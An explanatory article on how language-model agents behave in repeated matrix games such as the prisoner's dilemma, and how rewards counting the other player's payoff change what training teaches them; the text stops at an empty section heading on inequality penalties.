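# Training language-model agents on rewards that count other players' payoffs in repeated matrix games

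## What is a repeated matrix game, and how does a language model play one?

In a repeated matrix game, two players each choose between two actions, round after round, and a fixed table gives the points each player earns for every combination of choices. Social scientists and biologists have used such games for decades to study when self-interested parties cooperate. In recent years, researchers have had language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, play them. A few groups have also trained models on the games by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Whoever sets up the training decides whether the reward counts only the model's own points or also the other player's, and this choice can turn the same table into two different learning problems.

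### The payoff table

The points are the players' payoffs. Both players move at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell of the table holds two payoffs, first the row player's and then the column player's. The best-known matrix game is the prisoner's dilemma, whose actions go by the names "cooperate" and "defect". Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model on this version:

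| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player, here called the partner, cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the partner, and an action is dominant if it is a best response to every choice the partner might make, as defection is here. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

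Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. A social dilemma is a game in which self-interested play leaves the group worse off, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists the usual conditions for one. A player's payoff from mutual cooperation must be higher than from mutual defection (R > P) and higher than from cooperating alone (R > S). The pair's total payoff must be higher when both cooperate than when one exploits the other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect (T > R or P > S). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls T − R greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S fear, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both equal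 1 in the table above.

A second version, with 5 in place of 4, is at least as common. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on it in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, and Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used it to study how an existing model reasons in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. The change doubles greed from 1 to 2. It also raises the pair's total from 4 to 5 when only one player defects, which is close to the 6 they get from mutual cooperation. Results from the two tables are therefore not quite interchangeable.

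### Three other games, three other difficulties

Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on further games, including stag hunt, chicken and Bach-or-Stravinsky. The table below lists their payoffs alongside those of both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, using C and D for the two actions. The last column gives the single-round equilibria in which neither player randomises.

| Game | Both C | Row C, partner D | Row D, partner C | Both D | Equilibria |
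|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | both D |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | both D |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | both C; both D |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | one C, one D (either way round) |
| Bach-or-Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | both C; both D |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while each can catch a hare alone. Greed gives a player no reason to desert a partner who hunts the stag, since the deserter gets 3 instead of 4. But a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0, so each has to trust the other to join. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for joining and 1 + 2p for deserting, so a player should join only when p is above one half. Other versions make hunting the hare safer. The general form in *Environment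 Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) allows the hare's payoff to be the same whatever the partner does.

Chicken is named after two drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has greed but no fear, because a player whose partner holds course gets 1 point for swerving and 0 for crashing. The payoff table doesn't indicate which player should give way. In this version, one-sided defection yields 5 points in total and mutual cooperation only 4. This breaks the condition 2R > T + S, so under the strict definition the game is not a social dilemma. Two players who took turns defecting would average 2.5 points each, more than the 2 they get from constant cooperation.

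Bach-or-Stravinsky, which older texts call the Battle of the Sexes, is about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They earn points only if they choose the same concert. Neither action is kinder than the other, so "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. If the players cannot agree and choose at random, in equilibrium each picks their favourite three times in five. They then meet slightly less than half the time and average 1.2 points each, whereas taking turns would give them 2.5. People who play the game repeatedly tend to settle on taking turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two choices, but GPT-4 did not adopt the pattern.

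### What repetition changes

Once the same two players meet again and again, a player needs a strategy, meaning a rule that picks an action from what has happened so far. Three simple ones recur throughout the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the past. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the opening round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game the row strategy earns these totals:

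| Row strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

A defector can exploit an always-cooperate player in every round. Tit-for-tat loses only the opening round to a defector, and it does as well as always-cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate. Always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat can each be written as five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), an influential study of small learners, restricts its players to strategies like these, which remember only the previous round.

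Whether players cooperate can depend on whether they know when the game will end. In a prisoner's dilemma round that both players know is the last, defection is again the best response, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so defection is the best response there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Akata and colleagues point out, a rational player who knows the number of rounds therefore defects throughout. Researchers who want to leave room for cooperation hide the number of rounds or make it random. The prompt used by Tirapongprasert and colleagues states a 70% chance of another round, although the games last thirty rounds.

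A related device is the discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each further round of delay multiplies a payoff. A player who receives payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on then values the whole game at

$$G = u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \dots$$

A 70% chance of continuing has the same effect on expected payoffs as a γ of 0.7. Piche and colleagues play ten rounds with γ at 0.9, so the tenth round counts for about 39% of the first. (A fixed length brings back the incentive to defect at the end, though they found no difference in practice between training with fixed and with random lengths.)

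Cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat if a player is patient enough. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move, which leaves three patterns to compare. In an endless game with the 4, 3, 1, 0 table, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), steady defection 4 + γ/(1 − γ), and alternation that begins with a defection 4/(1 − γ²). Cooperation beats both alternatives once γ exceeds 1/3. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, the threshold rises to 2/3. The 70% used by Tirapongprasert and colleagues is just above this threshold, and the 0.9 used by Piche and colleagues is well above it.

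So two tit-for-tat players can be in equilibrium, but two always-defect players still are too, however patient they are. A classic result called the folk theorem shows that the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, while the single round has one. Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium a learning program will end up in.

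### Turning a text model into a player

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To make a model play, Akata and colleagues turned the payoff table into written rules, added the history of earlier rounds and then a question, and read a single token of the reply as the move. A program then looked up the payoffs, added the result to both players' histories and sent the next prompt. They repeated this for ten rounds. The model itself does not change during the game, so it can adapt to its partner only through the history in the prompt.

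Researchers also have to choose the text around the table. Large models' training data contain a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, and a model that recognises the game may repeat what it has read instead of working from the payoffs. Many researchers therefore leave out the game's name and relabel the actions. Akata and colleagues used the letters F and J, Piche and colleagues used A and B, and *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used the colours green and brown. Tirapongprasert and colleagues withheld the name but kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma but changes the persona given to the model, the framing of the instructions and the format of the history.

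Experimenters must also decide what counts as an answer. Tirapongprasert and colleagues let their model reason at length, then had it name its action on a final line in a fixed format. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the model had to reply with one letter, B or Y, and the experimenters discarded any other reply and asked again. Piche and colleagues report that the output format they request can affect behaviour.

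### One round, step by step

In their training prompt, Tennant and colleagues first tell the model that it is playing a game with "another agent A" and must choose action1 or action2. They then give the 4, 3, 1, 0 table, with both players' payoffs in every cell, using action1 for cooperation and action2 for defection. The table is followed by a history of one round. In the printed example, the model played action2 and A played action1, so the model got 4 points and A got 0. Finally, they ask which action the model would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points" and require it to answer with only the action's label.

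Suppose A is a tit-for-tat program, which copies the model's previous move. The model defected last round, so A now plays action2. If the model answers action1, it gets 0 and A gets 4. If it answers action2, both get 1. The next prompt includes this round's outcome.

The model is Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Each label is two tokens long in its vocabulary, so the software cuts the reply off after two tokens. A reply that is neither label receives a penalty of −6 and leaves the partner's record of the model's moves unchanged. The penalty works only if the model sometimes produces a valid label. In about one in six of the early runs it never did, and training made no progress.

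### What training does to the probabilities

Before training, the model already has some probability of answering action1 to the prompt above. Say it is 0.6, with 0.4 for action2. Reinforcement learning draws answers at these odds, gives each a reward and adjusts the model's internal weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less so. In its simplest form the adjustment is

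$$\Delta\theta \propto A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the weights, s for the prompt, a for the answer, π for the probability the model gives that answer, and A for the advantage, the amount by which the reward beat the average. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. Tennant and colleagues used an elaboration of this rule called PPO, and Piche and colleagues one called GRPO.

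When the partner plays action2 and the reward is the model's own payoff, action1 earns 0 and action2 earns 1, for an average of 0.4. Action2 is 0.6 above the average and action1 is 0.4 below it, so training pushes towards defection. If the reward is instead the sum of both payoffs, action1 earns 4 and action2 earns 2, for an average of 3.2. Action1 is now above the average, so training pushes towards cooperation.

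This calculation covers only the current round. Piche and colleagues credit each move with the discounted sum of the rewards from that round onwards, so the partner's later replies count for or against the move.

### Payoff, stated goal and reward

The payoff, the stated goal and the reward in this example are easy to confuse. The payoff is what the table gives a player, the stated goal is the sentence in the prompt about the highest possible score, and the reward is the number that the training algorithm maximises. The payoff and the stated goal were the same in both calculations, and changing only the reward reversed the direction of learning.

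The reward never appears in the text that the model reads. Tennant and colleagues print a single training prompt for all their rewards, so the model they trained on the sum of payoffs was apparently still asked about scoring as many points as possible, which most naturally means its own points. Piche and colleagues likewise describe their summed version as the same algorithm with a different reward function. A reward also need not include payoffs. One reward in Tennant and colleagues' study is −3 when the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero for any other valid answer.

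A goal stated in the prompt can also influence how a model plays without any reward. The model in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* was told to maximise its payoff over a hundred rounds and received no training on the game. Piche and colleagues wrote a prompt that spells out tit-for-tat and tells the model to follow it, and an untrained model roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues tested whether a sentence in the prompt can replace an other-regarding reward, which is computed from both players' payoffs. They told untrained Gemma to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, but left the old question about the highest score at the end of the prompt. The test was inconclusive because the model could not produce valid labels with or without the added instruction.

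Many papers also call the payoffs "rewards", which makes them easy to confuse with the reward used in training. The letter R originally stood for the "reward" of mutual cooperation. Piche and colleagues, for example, trained a model on summed rewards and report its average reward against a defector. That average counts only the points the model earned for itself, not the sum it was trained to maximise.

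## What happens when each model is rewarded only for its own payoff?

When Piche and colleagues trained language models on an own-payoff reward, with each model playing a copy of itself, every model learned to play greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, this meant mutual defection and 1 point per round for each player, where steady cooperation would have earned 3. All of the models had earned more than this before training. Rewards that count other players' payoffs have to improve on this own-payoff result.

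### How models play before training

The first detailed experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Akata and colleagues had it play a prisoner's dilemma and told it the game would last ten rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the partner got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated throughout with a partner that always cooperated, and with a copy of itself. When another partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in the remaining nine. It scored 90 points instead of the 72 it would have scored by continuing to cooperate, but the pair's total fell from 154 to 100. GPT-4 hadn't simply missed the pattern, because it defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once. It started cooperating again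 when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

One model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These overall rates are not quite like for like, because most of the smaller models also played one another, while nine larger ones met only fixed programs. It is more informative to look at how often a model cooperates right after its partner has cooperated or defected:

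| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat, and GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more often after its partner defects, so the partner gains by defecting.

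The models also differ in how they end a game. Affonso's prompts gave the number of rounds, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in the tenth and last round 57% of the time, while people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for the Claude models, but he allows that they may not apply end-of-game reasoning to this kind of choice.

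Cooperation rates can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, but in *The Memory Curse* (2026) it cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it answered without reasoning first, however much history the prompt contained. People typically cooperate 20 to 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma experiments. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated well above that range or did not cooperate at all, whereas several of Affonso's models fall inside it. A cooperation rate measured after training is therefore of little use without a rate measured before training for the same model, prompt and partner.

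Some researchers suspected that models trained to reason at length would be more selfish. The main evidence comes from a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In the version in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally. With all seven in one group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so each player does best by giving nothing. But if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Before contributing, players also choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

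Over fifteen rounds, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people gave in the experiment the game was based on. The other three conventional models gave about 14 or 15. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. The prompt didn't set a goal, but o1-mini wrote in one explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. Llama and o1-mini showed the same patterns when the researchers changed the game's parameters and retold it as a story.

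But the reasoning models did not all behave alike. At its medium setting, o3-mini gave 11 tokens on average and never gave five or fewer. At its high setting it gave more on average, but 30% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer, though this figure is from a single run. Newer reasoning models fit the selfish description less well. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that their cooperation depended heavily on the partner's strategy, more than it did for models without a reasoning step. Reasoning seems to make a model respond more to its situation, which can mean free-riding in a game with many anonymous partners.

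### Three games for training

Piche and colleagues trained their models on three two-player games, each ten rounds long. One is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the actions relabelled A and B. In the other two, the models divide goods, so they choose amounts instead of A or B.

In Split No-Comm (short for "no communication"), two players divide hats, books and balls, ten of each in the printed tactics and prompts. In every round, each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players can see all the values. The game draws values so that the players disagree about at least one kind of item, while the whole collection is worth the same to both. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If the claims on an item add up to more than the supply, the game divides it in proportion to the claims. With q items available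 and claims of p₁ and p₂, the first player receives

$$\frac{q \, p_1}{\max(q,\; p_1 + p_2)}$$

Suppose a hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If Alice claims only the hats and Bob only the books, each earns 100 points. If Alice also claims all the books, she gets five of the ten, which adds 5 points to her score and takes 50 from Bob's. If both claim everything, each earns 55. Claiming everything is always slightly better for the player who does it and much worse for the other.

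Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. The only goods are ten coins. Each player receives a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. Neither knows who has won until they talk. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both state how many coins they want. The coins are divided by the same rule as before. Hands and claims are revealed before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it. The pair earns the most points when both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins. Over many rounds, each player wins about half the time.

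All three games have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average points per round that follow from the rules, if "cooperating" means leaving items to whoever values them more (and splitting them when the values are equal) and "greedy" means claiming everything:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player against cooperator | Cooperator against greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
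| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

The temptation to exploit a cooperator is much weaker in the two division games than in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploitation raises a player's score by two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma, but by only 5% in Trust-and-Split.

### What own-payoff training did

The models were small open models from the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) families, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and had already been trained to follow instructions. In self-play, the latest version of the model acted as both players, and the algorithm rewarded each player's moves using only that player's payoffs.

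In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above 1 point per round and drifted down to it. In the division games, the Qwen models first scored above the level of mutual greed, then collapsed back to it. Llama and Gemma started below that level and rose straight to it. In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed the maximum of every item, including those they barely valued. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins, so communication did not prevent the collapse.

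Piche and colleagues also tested whether the models turned greedy because they played only against their latest versions. They were adapting Advantage Alignment, an existing method that changes the training rule to encourage reciprocity, and had added stored earlier versions of the model as partners in about half the games. For this test, they removed the change to the training rule but kept the older partners, which left ordinary own-payoff training with more varied opponents. Qwen-2.5-7B then averaged exactly 1.0 point per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with no variation across three runs. It scored 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split, barely above the 82.5 and 27.5 that mutual greed yields.

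This result is fairly solid for small models because it held across three games and three model families. Piche and colleagues did not train large models with the same self-play method, so we don't know whether a model that starts as a strong reciprocator would end up behaving the same way.

### Why selfish players could still cooperate

The models learned to defect, which is the dominant strategy in a single round. But they were rewarded for their discounted total payoff over a whole game, and by that measure a selfish player does better to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

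In the infinitely repeated game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players who care only about their own payoffs can be in equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 point in that round and loses 3 in the next, so defecting brings no net gain if 3γ ≥ 1.

In the general game's notation, a player gains nothing by defecting once and then returning to cooperation if γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and gains nothing by defecting for good if γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, the two thresholds are 2/3 and 1/2, so alternating between defection and cooperation takes a higher γ to deter than defecting for good. Piche and colleagues use γ = 0.9, which exceeds both. If players in Split No-Comm choose only between cooperating and claiming everything, as in the table above, both thresholds are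 0.24.

The training games had a fixed length of ten rounds, which is a complication because a known last round gives players a reason to defect. At a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with tit-for-tat for ten rounds is worth 19.5 points with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoff table, and always defecting is worth 10.5. The best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round, for 20.3, so a player facing tit-for-tat gains by defecting only at the end. Two players who both learned this could still begin to defect earlier and earlier, but the researchers saw no difference when they made the length random. In another experiment, they trained a new model on its own payoff against a fixed partner that already reciprocated, and it learned to cooperate, so the outcome of this kind of reward depended on the partner.

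### Why independent learners miss the cooperative outcome

The models began with some willingness to cooperate, and training removed it. The 4, 3, 1, 0 table shows how this can happen. If the model cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the model's average payoff in a round is

$$1 - x + 3y$$

Cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1 point whatever the partner does, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 3. If the partner cooperates 60% of the time regardless of the model's behaviour, the model averages 1.8 points by always cooperating and 2.8 by always defecting, so training lowers x.

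In self-play the partner is a copy of the model, so their cooperation rates, x and y, rise and fall together. Each player's payoff is then 1 + 2x, which is highest when both always cooperate. The training rule does not account for this because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed while it adjusts the model's own moves. It gives a move credit for the partner's later replies in the same game, but not for the matching change that the update will make to the copy.

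Own-payoff training can therefore favour cooperation only through those replies. Let g be the partner's probability of cooperating after the model cooperates, minus its probability after the model defects. For tit-for-tat g is 1, and for a partner who ignores the model it is 0. If the partner reacts only to the last move, cooperating costs 1 point now and brings an average of 3g points in the next round, so it pays when

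$$3\gamma g > 1$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, g has to exceed 0.37. The threshold is higher for the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, where even a partner who always repays cooperation must punish at least 74% of defections to make steady cooperation the best reply.

An untrained model can cooperate often and still fall short of this, because what counts is how much its cooperation depends on the partner's. The last column of the table of Affonso's results, divided by 100, is a rough estimate of g. Claude Opus 4.6 comes out at 0.88 and GPT-5 Nano at 0.01. A selfish learner would have good reason to cooperate with a partner like the first and none to cooperate with a partner like the second. (The estimate is rough because Affonso pooled several games and partners, and a real model may react to more than the last move.)

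When g is too low, both copies learn to defect more often, and the process is self-reinforcing. Rounds that follow mutual cooperation become rare, so the model gets little practice at keeping cooperation going. Once the partner defects whatever the model does, a model that tries cooperating loses a point each time and gains nothing. To escape mutual defection, both copies would have to start reciprocating at about the same time, and neither is rewarded for going first.

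Much smaller learners behave the same way, so the problem is not specific to language models. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, pairs of learners with only a few adjustable probabilities each followed their own expected payoff and ended up defecting in every situation. The researchers calculated each update exactly, without sampling any games, so sampling noise can't explain the defection. When they had each learner account for how its behaviour would affect the partner's next update, most pairs learned tit-for-tat. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports mutual defection among small learners that each maximise their own return. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria of the endlessly repeated game as "notoriously hard to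 converge to" for self-interested learners.

Agents rewarded only for their own payoff can still learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studied simple programs that keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Under some starting conditions, they learned a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. They did not learn it when any one of three conditions failed.

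A more varied set of partners may also help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models (the broad class of networks that includes language models) against diverse partners and reached cooperation with ordinary reinforcement learning. According to their explanation, a model trained this way adapts to its partner during a game, so the partner can put pressure on it, and when both players can do this, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. Piche and colleagues' stored partners were all earlier versions of the same model and may have been too similar to produce this effect.

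## Which other-regarding rewards are there, and how does each change the game?

A designer can change the reward to try to avoid the mutual defection that results from training each agent on its own payoff. To see how a new reward changes the game, the designer replaces each payoff in the table with the corresponding reward and works out the best responses again.

Social psychologists use the same procedure to explain why people cooperate more than game theory predicts. According to interdependence theory, people start with the "given matrix" of payoffs set by the game's rules, adjust each outcome for how much they care about the other player, and act on the resulting "effective matrix". McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to learning agents, where the designer makes the adjustment. All the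 rewards below are calculated from the players' payoffs. Rewards that depend on the moves instead, such as Tennant and colleagues' penalty for betraying a cooperator, come up later with the language models trained on them.

### Adding part of the partner's payoff

The simplest other-regarding reward multiplies the partner's payoff by a social weight a and adds it to the agent's own:

$$r = u_{\text{own}} + a \, u_{\text{partner}}$$

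An a of 0 gives the own-payoff reward and an a of 1 gives the summed reward. With the letters T, R, P and S for the four payoffs, the row player's table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + aR | S + aT |
| **Defect** | T + aS | P + aP |

Against a cooperator, cooperating brings the higher reward if R + aR > T + aS. Against a defector, it does so if S + aT > P + aP. Solving each for a gives two thresholds:

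$$a > \frac{T-R}{R-S} \;\;\text{(against a cooperator)} \qquad a > \frac{P-S}{T-P} \;\;\text{(against a defector)}$$

In both fractions, the numerator is what the agent loses by cooperating and the denominator is what its partner gains. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3, so both thresholds are 1/3, and any higher weight makes cooperation dominant.

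The 5, 3, 1, 0 game is less well behaved. Its thresholds are 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector, so a weight between the two has opposite effects on the two replies. With a at one half, the table is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1.5 |

Each player's best response is now to do the opposite of what its partner does, so the game is a game of chicken. In the equilibria where neither player randomises, one exploits the other. A designer who adds moderate concern for the partner, expecting moderate cooperation, may therefore train one model to exploit and the other to tolerate it.

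The order of the thresholds depends on whether T + S is larger than R + P. If T + S is larger, as in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, intermediate weights produce chicken. If it is smaller, they produce a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. For example, payoffs of 4, 3, 2, 0 give a coordination game for any weight between 1/3 and 1. The 4, 3, 1, 0 game has no intermediate range because the two sums are equal.

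Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask a closely related question: how large a share of the total payoff must each player receive, on top of its own payoff, before the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium? For a prisoner's dilemma with n players, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c its cost, they find

$$\frac{c}{b(n-1) - c}$$

With two players, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the required share of the total payoff is 1/2. A player who receives its own payoff plus half the total counts its own points 1.5 times and its partner's 0.5 times, which is the same ratio as a social weight of 1/3. Their formula for public goods games can be applied to the version in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which has seven players and a multiplier of 1.6. There, contributing increases a player's reward only if it weights every other player's tokens at more than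 about 0.56. In some games, including the tragedy of the commons, the required share is infinite, so no social weight below 1 is enough.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, mostly avoid weights above 1, because an agent that values its partner's payoff above its own may make sacrifices that lower the total. In the chicken game with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, both drivers always swerve once the weight a exceeds 2. They then earn 4 points between them, although they would earn 5 if only one swerved.

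In a repeated game, a weight below the threshold can also make cooperation worthwhile with partners who reciprocate only weakly. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game with a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish player needs the partner's cooperation rate to be at least 0.37 higher after the player cooperates than after the player defects. With a = 0.2, cooperating lowers the agent's reward in that round by 0.4 instead of 1, and the partner's cooperation in return raises it by 2.8 instead of 3, so a difference of 0.16 is enough.

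### The same weight as an angle

Psychologists call a person's preferred way of dividing resources between themselves and others their social value orientation. They draw it as a direction on a ring, with one's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turn the angle θ into a reward:

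$$r = u_{\text{own}}\cos\theta + u_{\text{partner}}\sin\theta$$

Dividing by cos θ, which leaves the best responses unchanged when cos θ is positive, turns this into the weighted reward with a equal to tan θ. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it gives both payoffs equal weight, and at 90° it counts only its partner's. Negative angles are competitive, since the agent then gains when its partner loses. The threshold in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game is about 18°. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, angles from 14° to 34° produce chicken.

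Madhushani and colleagues trained small neural networks on a spatial version of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Two players walk around a grid and pick up green tokens for cooperation or red ones for defection. When they meet, each player's mix of tokens determines its probability of cooperating. The four agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and those with higher angles collected a higher share of green tokens. Each agent either cooperated or defected regardless of its partner's behaviour, as expected when a single action is dominant. None of the four angles lay between 14° and 34°, so the experiment did not test whether agents in that range learn to play chicken.

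The same angle can mean different things in different papers. McKee and colleagues treat it as a target for how the payoffs are divided. They calculate the angle of the actual outcome, arctan(partner's payoff / own payoff), and subtract a penalty from the agent's own payoff in proportion to the distance from the target. Let k be the penalty for missing by 45°. With a target of 45°, the 4, 3, 1, 0 game becomes:

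| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −k |
| **Defect** | 4 − k | 1 |

If k is above 1, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Defecting remains the best response to a defector however large k is, because mutual defection gives each player 1 point, which meets the target of equal payoffs just as exactly as 3 points each. With a target of 90°, cooperation is dominant if k is above 1.

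McKee and colleagues' results agree with this calculation, although their games are much more complicated. In Cleanup, five agents earn points by picking apples, but the apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Selfish populations averaged a total of −9.9 points (totals can be negative because agents can fine each other), populations with a target of 45° averaged 1.1, and populations with a target of 90° averaged 564. The comparison somewhat favours the 90° agents, because the researchers had chosen the size of the penalty by testing agents of that type.

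*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a third definition, which adds the angle-weighted payoffs to the agent's own payoff instead of replacing that payoff with them. The agent's own points therefore count twice. If the added term has a strength of 1 and covers only the current round, an angle of 45° corresponds to a social weight of 0.41. Under those conditions, 45° turns the 5, 3, 1, 0 game into chicken, whereas it makes cooperation dominant under the first definition and can produce a coordination game under the second.

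### Penalising inequality

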